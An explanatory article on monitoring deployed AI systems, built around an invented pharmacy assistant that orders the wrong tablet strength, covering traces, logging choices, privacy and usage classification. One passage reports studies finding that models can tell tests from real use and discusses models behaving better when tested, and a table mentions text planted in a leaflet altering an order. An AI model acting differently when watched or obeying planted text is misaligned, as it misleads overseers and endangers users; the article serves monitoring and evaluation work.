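# Measuring the safety of a deployed AI system: its inputs, internal processing, outputs and downstream effects

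## What is measured in a deployed AI system, and why

An AI system consists of a model and everything its operator adds to it, including instructions, retrieved documents, tools, memory and filters. Once people use the system for real tasks, the operator can record what it receives, read some of what happens inside the model, check what it says and does, and track the effects on other software and on people. Engineers call this post-deployment monitoring. For safety, the aim is to learn whether the system behaves in ways that could hurt someone, how often it does so, and whether anyone was harmed.

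### One request, four points of measurement

In an invented example, a customer writes to a pharmacy's chat assistant that she has almost run out of her 10 mg blood-pressure tablets and wants more. She also asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The assistant's software fetches the leaflet for the tablets and passes it to the model, along with her message and the pharmacy's standing instructions. The model then produces two outputs. The customer sees only the first, an answer that includes advice to ask a pharmacist before combining the two medicines and a statement that a refill is on its way. The second is a refill request with the drug, strength and quantity, which the model sends to a second AI agent that handles orders. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools.

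The operator can take measurements at four points along this path.

*Inputs* are everything the model receives, which here means the message, the leaflet and the instructions. A useful record includes where each piece came from (its provenance), because an instruction from the pharmacy deserves more trust than the same words in a document from the web.

*Internal processing* is what the model computes between receiving an input and producing an output. An activation probe, a small classifier trained on the numbers a model computes internally, might detect that a conversation concerns an overdose. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This chain of thought might show the model comparing two tablet strengths.

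*Outputs* are the answer and the refill request. An operator who checks only the chat will miss an error in the order.

*Downstream effects* are whatever follows: how the ordering agent handles the request, what the pharmacy dispenses, what the customer takes and how she fares.

A trace is the linked record of all these steps across every component. A trajectory is one agent's full sequence of messages, reasoning and tool calls on one task. A monitor is any classifier, model or person that examines a trace and decides whether to flag it. A flag marks a case as possibly unsafe, and someone still has to check whether it is.

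### Why tests before release are not enough

In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), a report published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) call developers' pre-release testing valuable. Their only objection is that most of it takes place in controlled environments that leave out the dynamics of real use. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a NIST research blog post, Keller, Steed and Bergman list as an open question how well pre-release evaluations predict a system's functioning, risks and impacts after release.

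One source of the gap between testing and deployment is that real inputs differ from test inputs. Customers of a pharmacy assistant misspell drug names, paste in half a leaflet or ask on behalf of a parent, and a test author may not think of these cases. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that hand-written test prompts can be narrow or unrepresentative. OpenAI has tried to address this by replaying past conversations with a new model before its release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes the method, which drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Its forecasts of misbehaviour were substantially more accurate than the baselines in categories whose real rates changed by at least half. But the sample excluded business accounts, traffic from other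 companies' software and any conversation with a file attached, so it would largely leave out conversations with a pharmacy assistant that runs on a developer's programming interface and reads leaflets. Replay also relies on past conversations, and Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) note in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that users change their behaviour in response to what a system tells them.

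Testing a system once on a question is not enough, even if the question is perfectly representative, because the same input can produce different outputs. Some of this variation is deliberate. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each next word is. Setting it to zero should remove the variation but often doesn't. *GYROval* (2026) describes an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. The completions differed because of how the hardware grouped requests for processing, and they became identical only after the lab replaced that part of the software.

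Safety behaviour also varies between runs. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that models flipped between refusing and complying with the same prompt at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature zero and 19.4% at temperature one. Testing each prompt once misclassified 7.6% of the prompts. Rarer failures are even harder to catch before deployment. If the pharmacy assistant answers a common question wrongly once in 1,000 tries, a single test of that question will almost certainly pass, but if 10,000 customers ask it, about ten will get a wrong answer.

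The system itself also changes when the model's developer ships an update, the pharmacy replaces its leaflet database, or someone adjusts a filter or updates the ordering agent. Each part may pass its own test and still fail in combination with the others. Drift is a change over time in the inputs a system receives or in how it responds to them, and a test run before the change cannot detect it.

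Some tests leave out parts of the deployed system. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a simulator for customer-service agents that ran 100 trajectories in under ten minutes and caught real faults, including failed tool calls. But when an agent calls a tool that would change something in the world, the simulator returns a made-up response in the correct format, so it does not test the behaviour, delays or side effects of the systems behind the tool. For the pharmacy, a simulator like this could confirm that the assistant sends a well-formed refill request, but it could not show what the ordering agent does with that request.

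The remaining problem is that some models can tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from deployment, and asked them which were which. The score, AUROC, is how often a model ranks a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each family of closed models, the newest scored highest.

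If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its test results overstate how well it behaves in use. Li and colleagues asked models directly whether they were being tested, so their study doesn't show whether a model would notice a test unprompted, or would act differently if it did. Their deployment transcripts also came from public sources, which may not resemble any one company's traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often in replayed conversations as in production, which was not true of traditional evaluations. More realistic tests can therefore narrow the gap between tested and deployed behavior, but they don't cover updates made after the test.

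### From hazard to harm

Suppose the assistant's answer to the customer is faultless, but its refill request specifies 20 mg tablets instead of 10 mg. The system has not yet caused harm, and it may never do so.

The wrong strength is a hazard, meaning a system behaviour or condition that could lead to harm. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar definition from safety engineering, where a hazard is a condition in which a property of a system has moved outside its expected bounds. Exposure is contact between the hazard and a person or system it could affect. The ordering agent is exposed when it receives the request, and the customer when she takes the first 20 mg tablet. Harm is actual damage to a person, group, organisation or environment. The customer is harmed if, for instance, her blood pressure drops and she faints and breaks a wrist.

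The chain from mistake to injury can break at any step. The ordering agent might compare the request with the prescription and reject it, or a pharmacist might spot the mismatch. The customer might take the stronger tablets for a month and feel no different. The assistant made the same mistake in each case, so the number of mistakes is a poor measure of the number of injuries. A mistake can also spread. If the ordering agent copies "20 mg" into the customer's file, next month's refill will repeat the error without any new fault in the assistant. This is propagation, in which a system's output or behaviour passes into other systems or to people beyond the first user.

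Each point of measurement covers a different part of the chain that leads to harm. At the input, the operator can find conditions that create a hazard or make one more likely, such as an outdated leaflet. Internal readings can show signs of a hazard before the system acts. The output contains the hazard itself, "20 mg" in the order, but doesn't show whether anyone dispensed or swallowed the tablets. The operator can detect exposure and harm only downstream, from the ordering agent's log, the dispensing record and the customer's own report. If the customer breaks a wrist after taking a wrong dose, the operator still needs evidence of what would have happened without it to show that the dose caused the injury.

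Researchers have mostly measured models and their outputs. Rismani and colleagues collected 791 measures of AI systems' adherence to ethical principles from 257 papers and sorted them by the part of the system that each one assesses. Of these measures, 57.3% assessed the model, 42.6% the output, 25.4% the interaction between user and output, and 16.2% the data or input, with some measures counted in several categories. They found no measurement of a single component that anyone had traced empirically to harm that users experienced downstream. Only about 27% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, so most gave no indication of how bad a result had to be to signal a hazard. The review's database search ended in August 2023, so the review is better evidence of research habits than of what operators do now.

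CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, similarly distinguishes evaluations of a model's outputs from evaluations of how those outputs affect what people do. It warns that many safety metrics are proxies for the risk in question. A proxy such as the number of wrong strengths in refill requests can still be useful, but it should not be reported as the number of customers injured.

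### What a flag count can and cannot tell

Nobody can read every trace from a busy system, so most measurements produce flags. Three terms describe how the flags relate to actual errors, and a hypothetical month at the pharmacy illustrates them. The assistant handles 10,000 requests, and 20 of the resulting refill requests are wrong. A monitor flags 50 requests, of which 15 are wrong.

Prevalence is the true share of cases that have the property being measured, here 20 in 10,000. Recall is the share of truly unsafe cases that the monitor flags, here 15 of 20. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly unsafe, here 15 of 50. The monitor therefore catches most of the unsafe cases, even though most of its flags are false alarms.

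The pharmacy does not know at the start that there are 20 errors. It can find the monitor's precision by checking the 50 flagged requests by hand. The five errors the monitor missed are among the 9,950 unflagged requests, and without an estimate of how many were missed, the pharmacy cannot calculate the monitor's recall or the prevalence of errors. If the number of flags falls one month, the assistant may be making fewer errors, or the monitor may be missing more of them.

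### The state of the field: NIST AI 800-4

NIST AI 800-4 is the broadest recent attempt to find out how far practitioners have got with measuring deployed AI systems. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published it in March 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* now lists the centre as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The centre held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 experts from federal agencies, another had 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and the third, for the NIST AI Consortium, had 157 attendees. Staff also reviewed the literature, starting with 23 papers and ending with 87. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements by theme and placed excerpts from the papers under the same headings.

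In the resulting definition of post-deployment monitoring, "monitoring" covers any measurement, continuous or not, and "post-deployment" begins once a system is at least partly in operation. A trial of the pharmacy assistant in a single branch would count. Rao and colleagues divide the work into six categories, each shown here with an example question for the pharmacy.

| Category | What it measures | At the pharmacy |
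|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system continues to work as intended | Do answers still match the current leaflets? |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Do refill requests arrive, and do the logs survive? |
| Human factors | Interactions between people and the system | Do customers understand the warnings? |
| Security | Vulnerability to attack and misuse | Can text planted in a leaflet change an order? |
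| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Does the handling of health data follow the rules? |
| Large-scale impacts | System properties with wide downstream effects | Does the assistant serve some groups of patients worse? |

These categories sort measurements by purpose, so a single category can include measurements taken at more than one of the four points. For example, a security check on the assistant would examine both the leaflets it receives and the orders it sends out. The categories also overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, but Vadlamani and colleagues adopt all six as targets for audits.

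The main finding is that best practices, validated methods and common terminology are still immature. One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others described logs scattered across separate systems and a shortage of trustworthy labels to check a monitor against. This shortage is the same problem the pharmacy had with its five missed errors, on a larger scale. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues said may mean that research has neglected the subject.

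When terms are used loosely, two parties can measure the same system carefully and reach opposite verdicts because they are measuring different things. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool's false alarms fell disproportionately on Black defendants, and the developer replied that it met a different standard of fairness, calibration across groups.

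NIST AI 800-4 records expert opinion. It tests no monitoring method, its workshop quotations come from notes, and its literature review stops at June 2025. However, later evidence is consistent with its findings. In May 2026 NIST held another workshop, on managing AI incidents, with more than 400 participants. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants still found limitations in monitoring and evidence collection, and still wanted consistent terms for classifying incidents. They also said that investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident because a system's outputs vary.

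To keep the problem tractable, Rao and colleagues also limit their subject to an AI system and the components that interact with it directly. They leave out societal indicators, broad economic trends and the spread of AI models. At the pharmacy, their scope includes the ordering agent and the customer's conversation with the assistant, but not whether patients across a town now consult pharmacists less or are worse off as a result. Those effects can't be determined from the assistant's logs. Researchers would need health records, surveys and a comparison with people who never used the assistant.

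## Deciding what to record and building the record

It is safer to choose what to record by working backwards from the claim that the records have to support. An operator who keeps whatever the software happens to log may find, months later, that a fact needed for an investigation is missing. The pharmacy, for example, might want its records to support the claim that "fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers give a dangerous dose".

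### From a claim to a list of fields

This claim is about answers, so its unit is a single message from the assistant. Changing the unit can change whether the claim holds. Suppose 10,000 customers receive 50,000 answers in one month, and four answers, each to a different customer, give a dangerous dose. That is 0.8 per 10,000 answers, so the claim holds. But it is 4 per 10,000 customers, so the same claim about customers would be false. If only 2,000 of the answers mention a dose, the rate among those is 20 per 10,000. All three figures are correct, so the pharmacy should choose its unit before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to pick the most flattering one.

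Some errors are visible only in a unit larger than a single answer. The assistant might tell a customer in one answer that she can take two tablets at a time, and in a later answer that she can repeat the dose every four hours. Either answer could be harmless alone, but together they exceed the daily limit. To count such errors, a reviewer has to judge whole conversations. If the assistant enters the wrong strength in a refill request, the error doesn't appear in any answer, so a reviewer has to judge the whole trajectory, including tool calls, to support a claim about orders. Counting how many people received a dangerous dose requires using the user as the unit, so the records must link each customer's conversations over time.

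Most of the fields are there so that a reviewer can judge whether an answer was dangerous. A dose that suits an adult can poison a child, so the reviewer needs the question, the answer and anything the customer said about age or other medicines. The reviewer also needs the leaflet as it stood on the day of the answer. The pharmacy needs a count of all answers, including those whose text it did not keep, because that count is the denominator of the fraction in its claim.

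The retention period depends on how long errors take to be discovered. A customer with a month's supply of the wrong tablets may not complain until she has finished them, and a pharmacist may need several weeks to investigate. Keeping the conversations for 90 days rather than 30 would cover that case. To compare this year's error rate with last year's, the pharmacy would need last year's counts and reviewers' verdicts, but not necessarily the conversations.

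### Building the trace

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for software to report its own activity. It calls the record of one step a span. Each span has an identifier, a start time and an end time. Every span except the first also has the identifier of its parent, the larger step it belongs to. All the spans from one request share a trace identifier. An investigator can use these identifiers to rebuild the request as a tree, even if the records arrive out of order.

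The project also publishes semantic conventions, which are agreed names for the fields in a span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines fields for model calls, document retrieval and tool calls. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* uses a coding assistant to show the usual arrangement, in which one span covers the agent's whole task and each model call and tool call has its own span beneath it.

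Here is the pharmacy customer's request in that form, as trace 7f3a in conversation c-2291. An asterisk marks anything the pharmacy added to the conventions.

| Span | Parent | Start | Operation | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 09:14:02.0 | invoke_agent | Agent: pharmacy-assistant |
| 2 | 1 | 09:14:02.1 | input filter* | Filter version 12*; passed* |
| 3 | 1 | 09:14:02.3 | retrieval | Leaflet 118, relevance 0.93; leaflet version 7* |
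| 4 | 1 | 09:14:02.8 | chat | Requested model-a; response from model-a-2026-08-20; prompt version 31*; stopped to call a tool |
| 5 | 1 | 09:14:04.4 | execute_tool | send_refill: 20 mg, 28 tablets; result: accepted, order 5530 |
| 6 | 1 | 09:14:04.9 | chat | Requested model-a; response from model-a-2026-08-20; prompt version 31*; finished answer |
| 7 | 1 | 09:14:06.7 | output filter* | Filter version 12*; passed* |

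The customer takes 10 mg tablets, but span 5 contains an order for 20 mg. An investigator would open version 7 of leaflet 118. If it covers only the 20 mg tablets, the search in span 3 fetched the wrong leaflet. If it covers both strengths, the model probably picked the wrong strength in span 4. The output filter passed the reply in span 7 because it checks only the text the customer sees.

Spans 4 and 6 name the model twice because the conventions have separate fields for the model that the software requested and the model that responded, which can differ. In an example from Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), the software requests "gpt-4o" and a dated version, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, responds. The developer can change the model behind the general name without changing the name, so an operator who records only the requested name may have no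 trace of an update.

The asterisks mark where the conventions fall short for safety work. For a model call, the conventions include the temperature and the reason the model stopped, but not the prompt version or the filter decision. For a retrieved document, they include an identifier and a relevance score, but neither shows whether someone has since edited the document. The pharmacy has to add the missing fields itself.

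### The status of the conventions

OpenTelemetry labels the conventions "Development", which means their names and structures may still change. A working group began writing them in April 2024, covering only model calls at first and later adding agents, tools and retrieval. According to Greptime, every release from version 1.37 to 1.41 changed the generative AI conventions. One change renamed the field for the model's provider. A dashboard that searched for the old name would miss every new record, and the pharmacy might mistake the gap for a fall in traffic.

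In June 2026 the project moved the conventions to their own repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the repository had no official release as of 21 August. Greptime, which sells a database for this kind of data, still considers the conventions safe enough to build on because the core concepts have settled. That seems reasonable if the operator stores the version of the conventions with every trace. OpenTelemetry tells existing logging software to keep its old format until the operator opts in to the new one, so two components of one system can write different formats at the same time.

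Adopting the conventions also doesn't guarantee a complete trace. Wang points out that spans for an agent's steps appear only if the software running the agent emits them, and that they don't reveal the model's private reasoning. The pharmacy should inspect some raw traces before relying on a product advertised as compatible.

### What a missing field makes impossible

| Missing field | What nobody can establish later |
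|---|---|
| Trace and parent identifiers | Which message led to which refill request |
| Model version or prompt version | Whether errors began with a model update or a prompt change |
| Leaflet version | Whether the leaflet was out of date or the model misread it |
| Tool arguments | Which strength the assistant ordered |
| Tool result | Whether the ordering agent accepted the request |
| Filter decision | Whether the model wrote a safe answer or a filter blocked a dangerous one |
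| Timestamps | Whether the order went out before or after the customer corrected herself |

The second row is a common source of confusion because operators and developers make changes independently. Suppose wrong strengths triple in a week when the pharmacy rewrote its instructions at 9:00 on Tuesday and the developer updated the model at 15:00. Without the version fields, the pharmacy would know only that wrong strengths rose that week. If every trace records both versions, the pharmacy can examine the six hours in which the new instructions ran on the old model. A rise that starts at 9:00 points to the instructions, while one that starts at 15:00 points to the update, either alone or in combination with the new instructions.

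If both changes had arrived at the same moment, even perfect version fields could not separate their effects. The pharmacy would have to rerun old requests with each combination of model and instructions, several times each because outputs vary. This requires the full text of the inputs. The conventions include a field for the seed, a number that some models accept to make their random choices repeatable, but OpenTelemetry says that using the same seed only makes the same result "more likely".

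The record should also include the filter's decisions. If the filter blocks nine out of ten dangerous answers, a log of delivered answers contains only one of them. The model could become much worse without the pharmacy noticing until the filter failed.

### Logging everything, a sample or only certain events

Full logging keeps every trace. Storage is cheap for a small operator. At 50 kilobytes a trace, the pharmacy's 10,000 monthly requests take up half a gigabyte. With traces of the same size, a service handling 100 million requests a day would add five terabytes daily, and its operator would also have to secure and search all that data. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) argues that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call of a bank's agents would be impractically expensive.

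Full logging avoids the bias from choosing which traces to keep, but it can still leave gaps. Software may cut long messages short, and some customers' contracts may forbid storage. If the longest conversations are also the riskiest, truncation removes evidence where errors are most common.

Random sampling keeps a fixed share of traces, for instance 1%. Srikumar and Nguyen draw a parallel with network security, where operators began to log one data packet in 1,000. A random sample represents ordinary traffic fairly, which makes it the natural basis for a claim about rates. It is poor at catching rare events. If 20 of the 10,000 refill requests are wrong, a 1% sample has about an 82% chance of containing none of them. (How large a sample a given claim needs is a matter for the later discussion of rates.)

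The sampling unit also has to match the unit the claim is about. If the software keeps 1% of spans rather than 1% of traces, it will almost never keep all seven spans of the customer's request. If it samples messages, customers who write a lot will dominate any conclusion about customers.

Event-triggered logging keeps a trace only when something happens, such as a complaint, a filter block or a mention of overdose. It takes little storage and collects many of the cases an investigator wants. But the traces it keeps are almost useless for estimating how common errors are. An operator who stored only the 50 flagged requests from the pharmacy's hypothetical month, 15 of them wrong, would see an error rate of 30%, when the true rate was 0.2%. The operator would also have no record of the five wrong requests that the monitor missed, so nobody could later measure the monitor's recall.

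OpenTelemetry lists a few fields, including the requested model and the server address, that software should fill in as soon as a model call begins because they can guide the decision on whether to keep the trace. At that moment, nobody knows which model version will respond or whether the answer will be wrong. To favour traces with errors, the software has to hold every trace temporarily and decide at the end.

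The methods work better together. The pharmacy could keep a random sample of all traces, add every trace that sets off a trigger, and record with each one why it was kept and how likely it was to be selected. Without that record, an analyst who pools the two groups will overstate the error rate.

Operators can also vary the detail with the stakes. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend heavier monitoring for an agent that runs compliance checks on loans than for one that summarises meetings. They cite Anthropic, which ran a light check on all traffic and used more intensive analysis only for suspicious cases. This cut the extra computation required by one set of safety classifiers from 23% to about 1%. The saving was in analysis rather than storage, but operators can use the same two-stage approach to decide which traces to keep in full. They need to be careful in following Srikumar and Nguyen's advice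 not to record every tool call. The pharmacy can safely skip the details of a lookup of opening hours, but if it skips the arguments of a refill request, it loses the only record of the wrong strength.

### Logs that several companies hold

The sample record ends at "accepted, order 5530". If a wholesaler runs the ordering agent, what happened next is in the wholesaler's log. The model's developer may hold internal readings and the decisions of its own safety filters, and a leaflet supplier may hold the history of edits. Srikumar and Nguyen describe the same problem at their hypothetical bank, where the companies that hold the data do not share it. Rao and colleagues also list poor sharing of information about data, model components and incidents as a difficulty in monitoring.

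Part of the problem is technical. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside software. Greptime explains that the agent and the tool server have typically started separate traces, with nothing to link them. The conventions have covered MCP since version 1.39. If both sides pass on the trace identifier, the server's span appears beneath the agent's. The same principle can link records across organisations, as a later section explains.

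An identifier is no help if the other company has deleted its half of the trace. Suppose the pharmacy keeps traces for 90 days and the wholesaler for 30. If a customer complains on day 60, the pharmacy can show what it ordered, but nobody can show what the ordering agent did with the request. The companies have to agree in advance how long to keep traces and who can access them.

Investigators can find it hard to tell who else holds records. OpenTelemetry warns that the field for the model provider may be wrong, because many hosting services imitate OpenAI's programming interface but pass requests to other companies' models. An investigator who relies on that field could ask the wrong company for its logs.

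Missing records can also be mistaken for a sign that nothing went wrong. In the summary of *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal*, OpenTelemetry notes that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. The pharmacy can check for missing records by comparing its count of refill requests with the wholesaler's count of orders received. If the wholesaler received 400 orders and the pharmacy logged 370 requests, some requests went unrecorded.

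### Privacy against evidence

A useful trace of the pharmacy conversation contains a person's illness, medicines and perhaps her child's age. OpenTelemetry treats instructions, messages and outputs as sensitive and by default records none of them. The operator can instead put the text directly in the spans, which suits trial systems, or store it separately and put only a reference in the spans. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for live systems with sensitive data or large volumes, since the operator can then let engineers see timings without seeing conversations.

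The default protects customers, but it leaves the pharmacy unable to check a single dose. Every other protection also costs some evidence:

- *Redaction* removes identifying details. If the software deletes "my six-year-old" along with the name, the reviewer can no longer tell that the dose was dangerous.
- *Aggregation* replaces conversations with counts. If the pharmacy later adopts a stricter definition of "dangerous", it cannot reclassify a daily total.
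- *Access limits* preserve the text but restrict who can read it. They can slow an urgent investigation, and they leave outsiders dependent on the operator's account.
- *Short retention* reduces what a thief could steal. It also deletes the record of any error that takes longer to surface.

One argument for privacy is that nearly all the stored conversations belong to people the assistant never harmed, and a leak would expose them all. Staff might also use the records for purposes customers never expected, such as marketing. And customers who fear being recorded may not mention a pregnancy or an addiction, which would make the assistant's answers more dangerous.

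The argument for keeping conversations as evidence is that a customer who receives a dangerous dose from the assistant may have no other way to prove it. Deleting conversations protects the customer, but it also protects the operator by destroying the record of its mistakes. If an operator keeps no conversations, no one can check its claim that its assistant is safe.

The risk of leaks is a strong objection to keeping all the text for years, but a much weaker one to keeping a small sample under tight control. Srikumar and Nguyen want the industry to build privacy into a shared trace format from the start, including rules on what to log, who has access and how long to keep it. Wang notes that OpenTelemetry leaves these choices to the operator. A workable policy for the pharmacy might be to keep versions, filter decisions and counts for a year, and the text of a random sample for 90 days under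 restricted access, or longer for any case under investigation.

This compromise also has drawbacks. If a customer complains late about a conversation that wasn't in the sample, the text will no longer exist. Records without text can still reveal private health information, for example when a customer number appears next to the leaflet for an HIV medicine.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Logging is mandatory for some systems. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring by the provider, who places the system on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. For most high-risk systems, the article does not list specific fields to record.

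Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Other laws, particularly data-protection law, can set a different period.

These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

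Whether a pharmacy chat assistant is high-risk depends on its functions and on whether, for example, EU law treats it as a medical device. If it is high-risk, a 90-day limit on all logs would be too short. But keeping only timestamps and version numbers for six months would not support the pharmacy's claim about dangerous doses, because a reviewer cannot judge a dose without seeing the assistant's answer.

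## Measuring what the system receives

The customer's message is a small part of the input to the pharmacy's model. The rest comes from the pharmacy, its suppliers and other software, and a fault in any of it can cause a wrong answer to an ordinary question.

### Labelling each input with its origin

| Input | Example at the pharmacy | What its provenance label should record |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | "I've almost run out of my 10 mg tablets" | Account, time, and whether she typed, pasted or attached the text |
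| Operator's instructions | "Tell customers to ask a pharmacist before combining medicines" | Author and version |
| Retrieved document | The leaflet for the tablets | Supplier, document number and version |
| Tool result | Current stock of the 10 mg tablets | Tool, time, and the call that produced the result |
| Memory | A saved note: "takes 20 mg" | The conversation behind the note, and who made the claim |
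| Another agent's message | "Order 5530 is delayed" | The agent, the company that runs it, and the agent's own sources |

The operator's instructions are easy to overlook because users never see them, and they can change while users' messages stay the same. For example, OpenAI occasionally updates the instructions it sends to ChatGPT's model with every query (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., *How People Use ChatGPT*, 2025).

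The software should label each text with its source when it fetches it, and store the label in the trace as a separate field. The text's own wording can't prove where it came from, since anyone can publish a web page that begins "Official notice from your pharmacy". It also helps to store a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone edits even one character. If two copies of a leaflet have the same version number but different hashes, someone has changed one without updating the number.

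Labels are easily lost when software rewrites or combines text. Suppose that in March the customer mistakenly tells the assistant that her doctor has doubled her dose. The assistant saves the note "takes 20 mg", and in September its software adds the note to her refill request. An investigator who sees only the note could think it came from her prescription. A label that points back to the March conversation would show that the customer was the only source. Messages from other agents also need labels that point to the original source, or a rumour from a web forum will look like information from a trusted supplier.

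The pharmacy can check for missing labels by rebuilding the model's full input from the labelled pieces and comparing it with the input the model received. Any extra text in the received input came from an unlabelled source. But a complete set of labels shows only where the text came from. A genuine leaflet from the right supplier can contain a misprint, and the leaflet may not have affected the model's output.

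### Classifying conversations that nobody reads

Provenance labels help to explain a single request. To learn what thousands of customers ask about, the pharmacy has to sort their messages into categories, preferably without staff reading about everyone's illnesses. The best-known method comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that works in four steps:

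1. *Extract attributes.* A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants done, with instructions to leave out private details. Software computes simpler attributes directly, such as the number of turns.
2. *Cluster.* Another model converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts them into groups.
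3. *Suppress small groups.* Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. *Summarise.* A model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and short description. A final model removes any description that still contains private information.

At the pharmacy, "can I take two of these instead of one?" might become "asks about changing the dose of a prescribed medicine" and be grouped with hundreds of similar questions.

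To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right high-level category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can sort conversations by topic, but much weaker evidence that it can judge how a model behaved or how a user felt. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) acknowledges that the original tests did not cover such judgements. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

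*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that privacy layers like these can still leak details of one person's conversation, in a test on a local copy of Clio with invented medical chats. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical against its real system. It also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the summaries it was about to publish, and they could not.

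Suppressing small groups is a serious drawback for safety work. If the minimum group size were 50 conversations, a dozen customers asking how to double an opioid dose could disappear from the results. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check. A few authorised staff can also trace results to individual accounts, so users have less privacy than in the research version.

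Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let outsiders design studies with it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of them. The results depended heavily on how the researchers worded their questions, and mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could compare a category with the conversations in it. The groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

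Categories can be misleading when the question assumes there is something to find. If the pharmacy asks a model "what did the assistant do wrong?" about every conversation, the model will find a fault in each one, however small. Anthropic recommends adding an option such as "nothing notable". It also warns that group titles can be exaggerated, so that ordinary legal guidance is labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". Because two runs on the same data produce different groups, Anthropic advises against using group sizes to measure how common a behaviour is. A classifier with fixed categories is better for that.

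### What two large usage studies found

OpenAI used fixed categories in its 2025 study of ChatGPT. Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. None of the researchers read the messages. Software removed identifying details, and a model then assigned each message to a category, using up to ten earlier messages as context. Without these, a message such as "10 more" would be impossible to classify.

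Three topics made up about 77% of use. Practical guidance, which includes tutoring and how-to advice, accounted for roughly 29%, and writing and information seeking for about 24% each by the end of the period. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% of the total in a year. The researchers also classed 49% of messages as asking for information or advice, 40% as asking the model to do a task, and 11% as expressing something without asking for either.

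The newest comparable figures come from OpenAI Signals, a data series that applies the same classifier instructions to a million messages a month. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026), practical guidance was still the largest topic in September 2026, at 28.1%, followed by writing at 21.4% and information seeking at 20.2%. Work-related messages made up 32.2%.

Both sources are more useful for describing ordinary use than for finding danger. The 2025 study covered only consumer accounts and excluded users who gave their age as under 18 or had opted out of model training, as well as deleted conversations and banned accounts. These exclusions protect privacy, but they remove many of the people most likely to be harmed or to cause harm. The categories are also broad. The 2025 classifier groups health, fitness, beauty and self-care together, so a question about a dangerous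 dose could fall into the same category as one of its examples, a question about how to do one's eyebrows.

The choice of categories and sample also affects the ranking. In a US panel of people who had agreed to share their ChatGPT history, requests for images and visual design came first, at 17.6% of conversations (Search Engine Journal, *6.9% Of ChatGPT Conversations Showed Purchase Intent In U.S. Panel*). The panel figures are shares of whole conversations, classified by main goal, while OpenAI's are shares of single messages, so the two are not directly comparable.

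### Why topic and wording do not establish intent

Three customers ask a pharmacy's AI assistant, "How many of these tablets would be dangerous?" One is a parent whose toddler has opened the packet, another is a nursing student, and the third is thinking of taking an overdose. A perfect topic classifier would put all three messages in the same category. A customer might explain why they are asking, but the explanation could be false.

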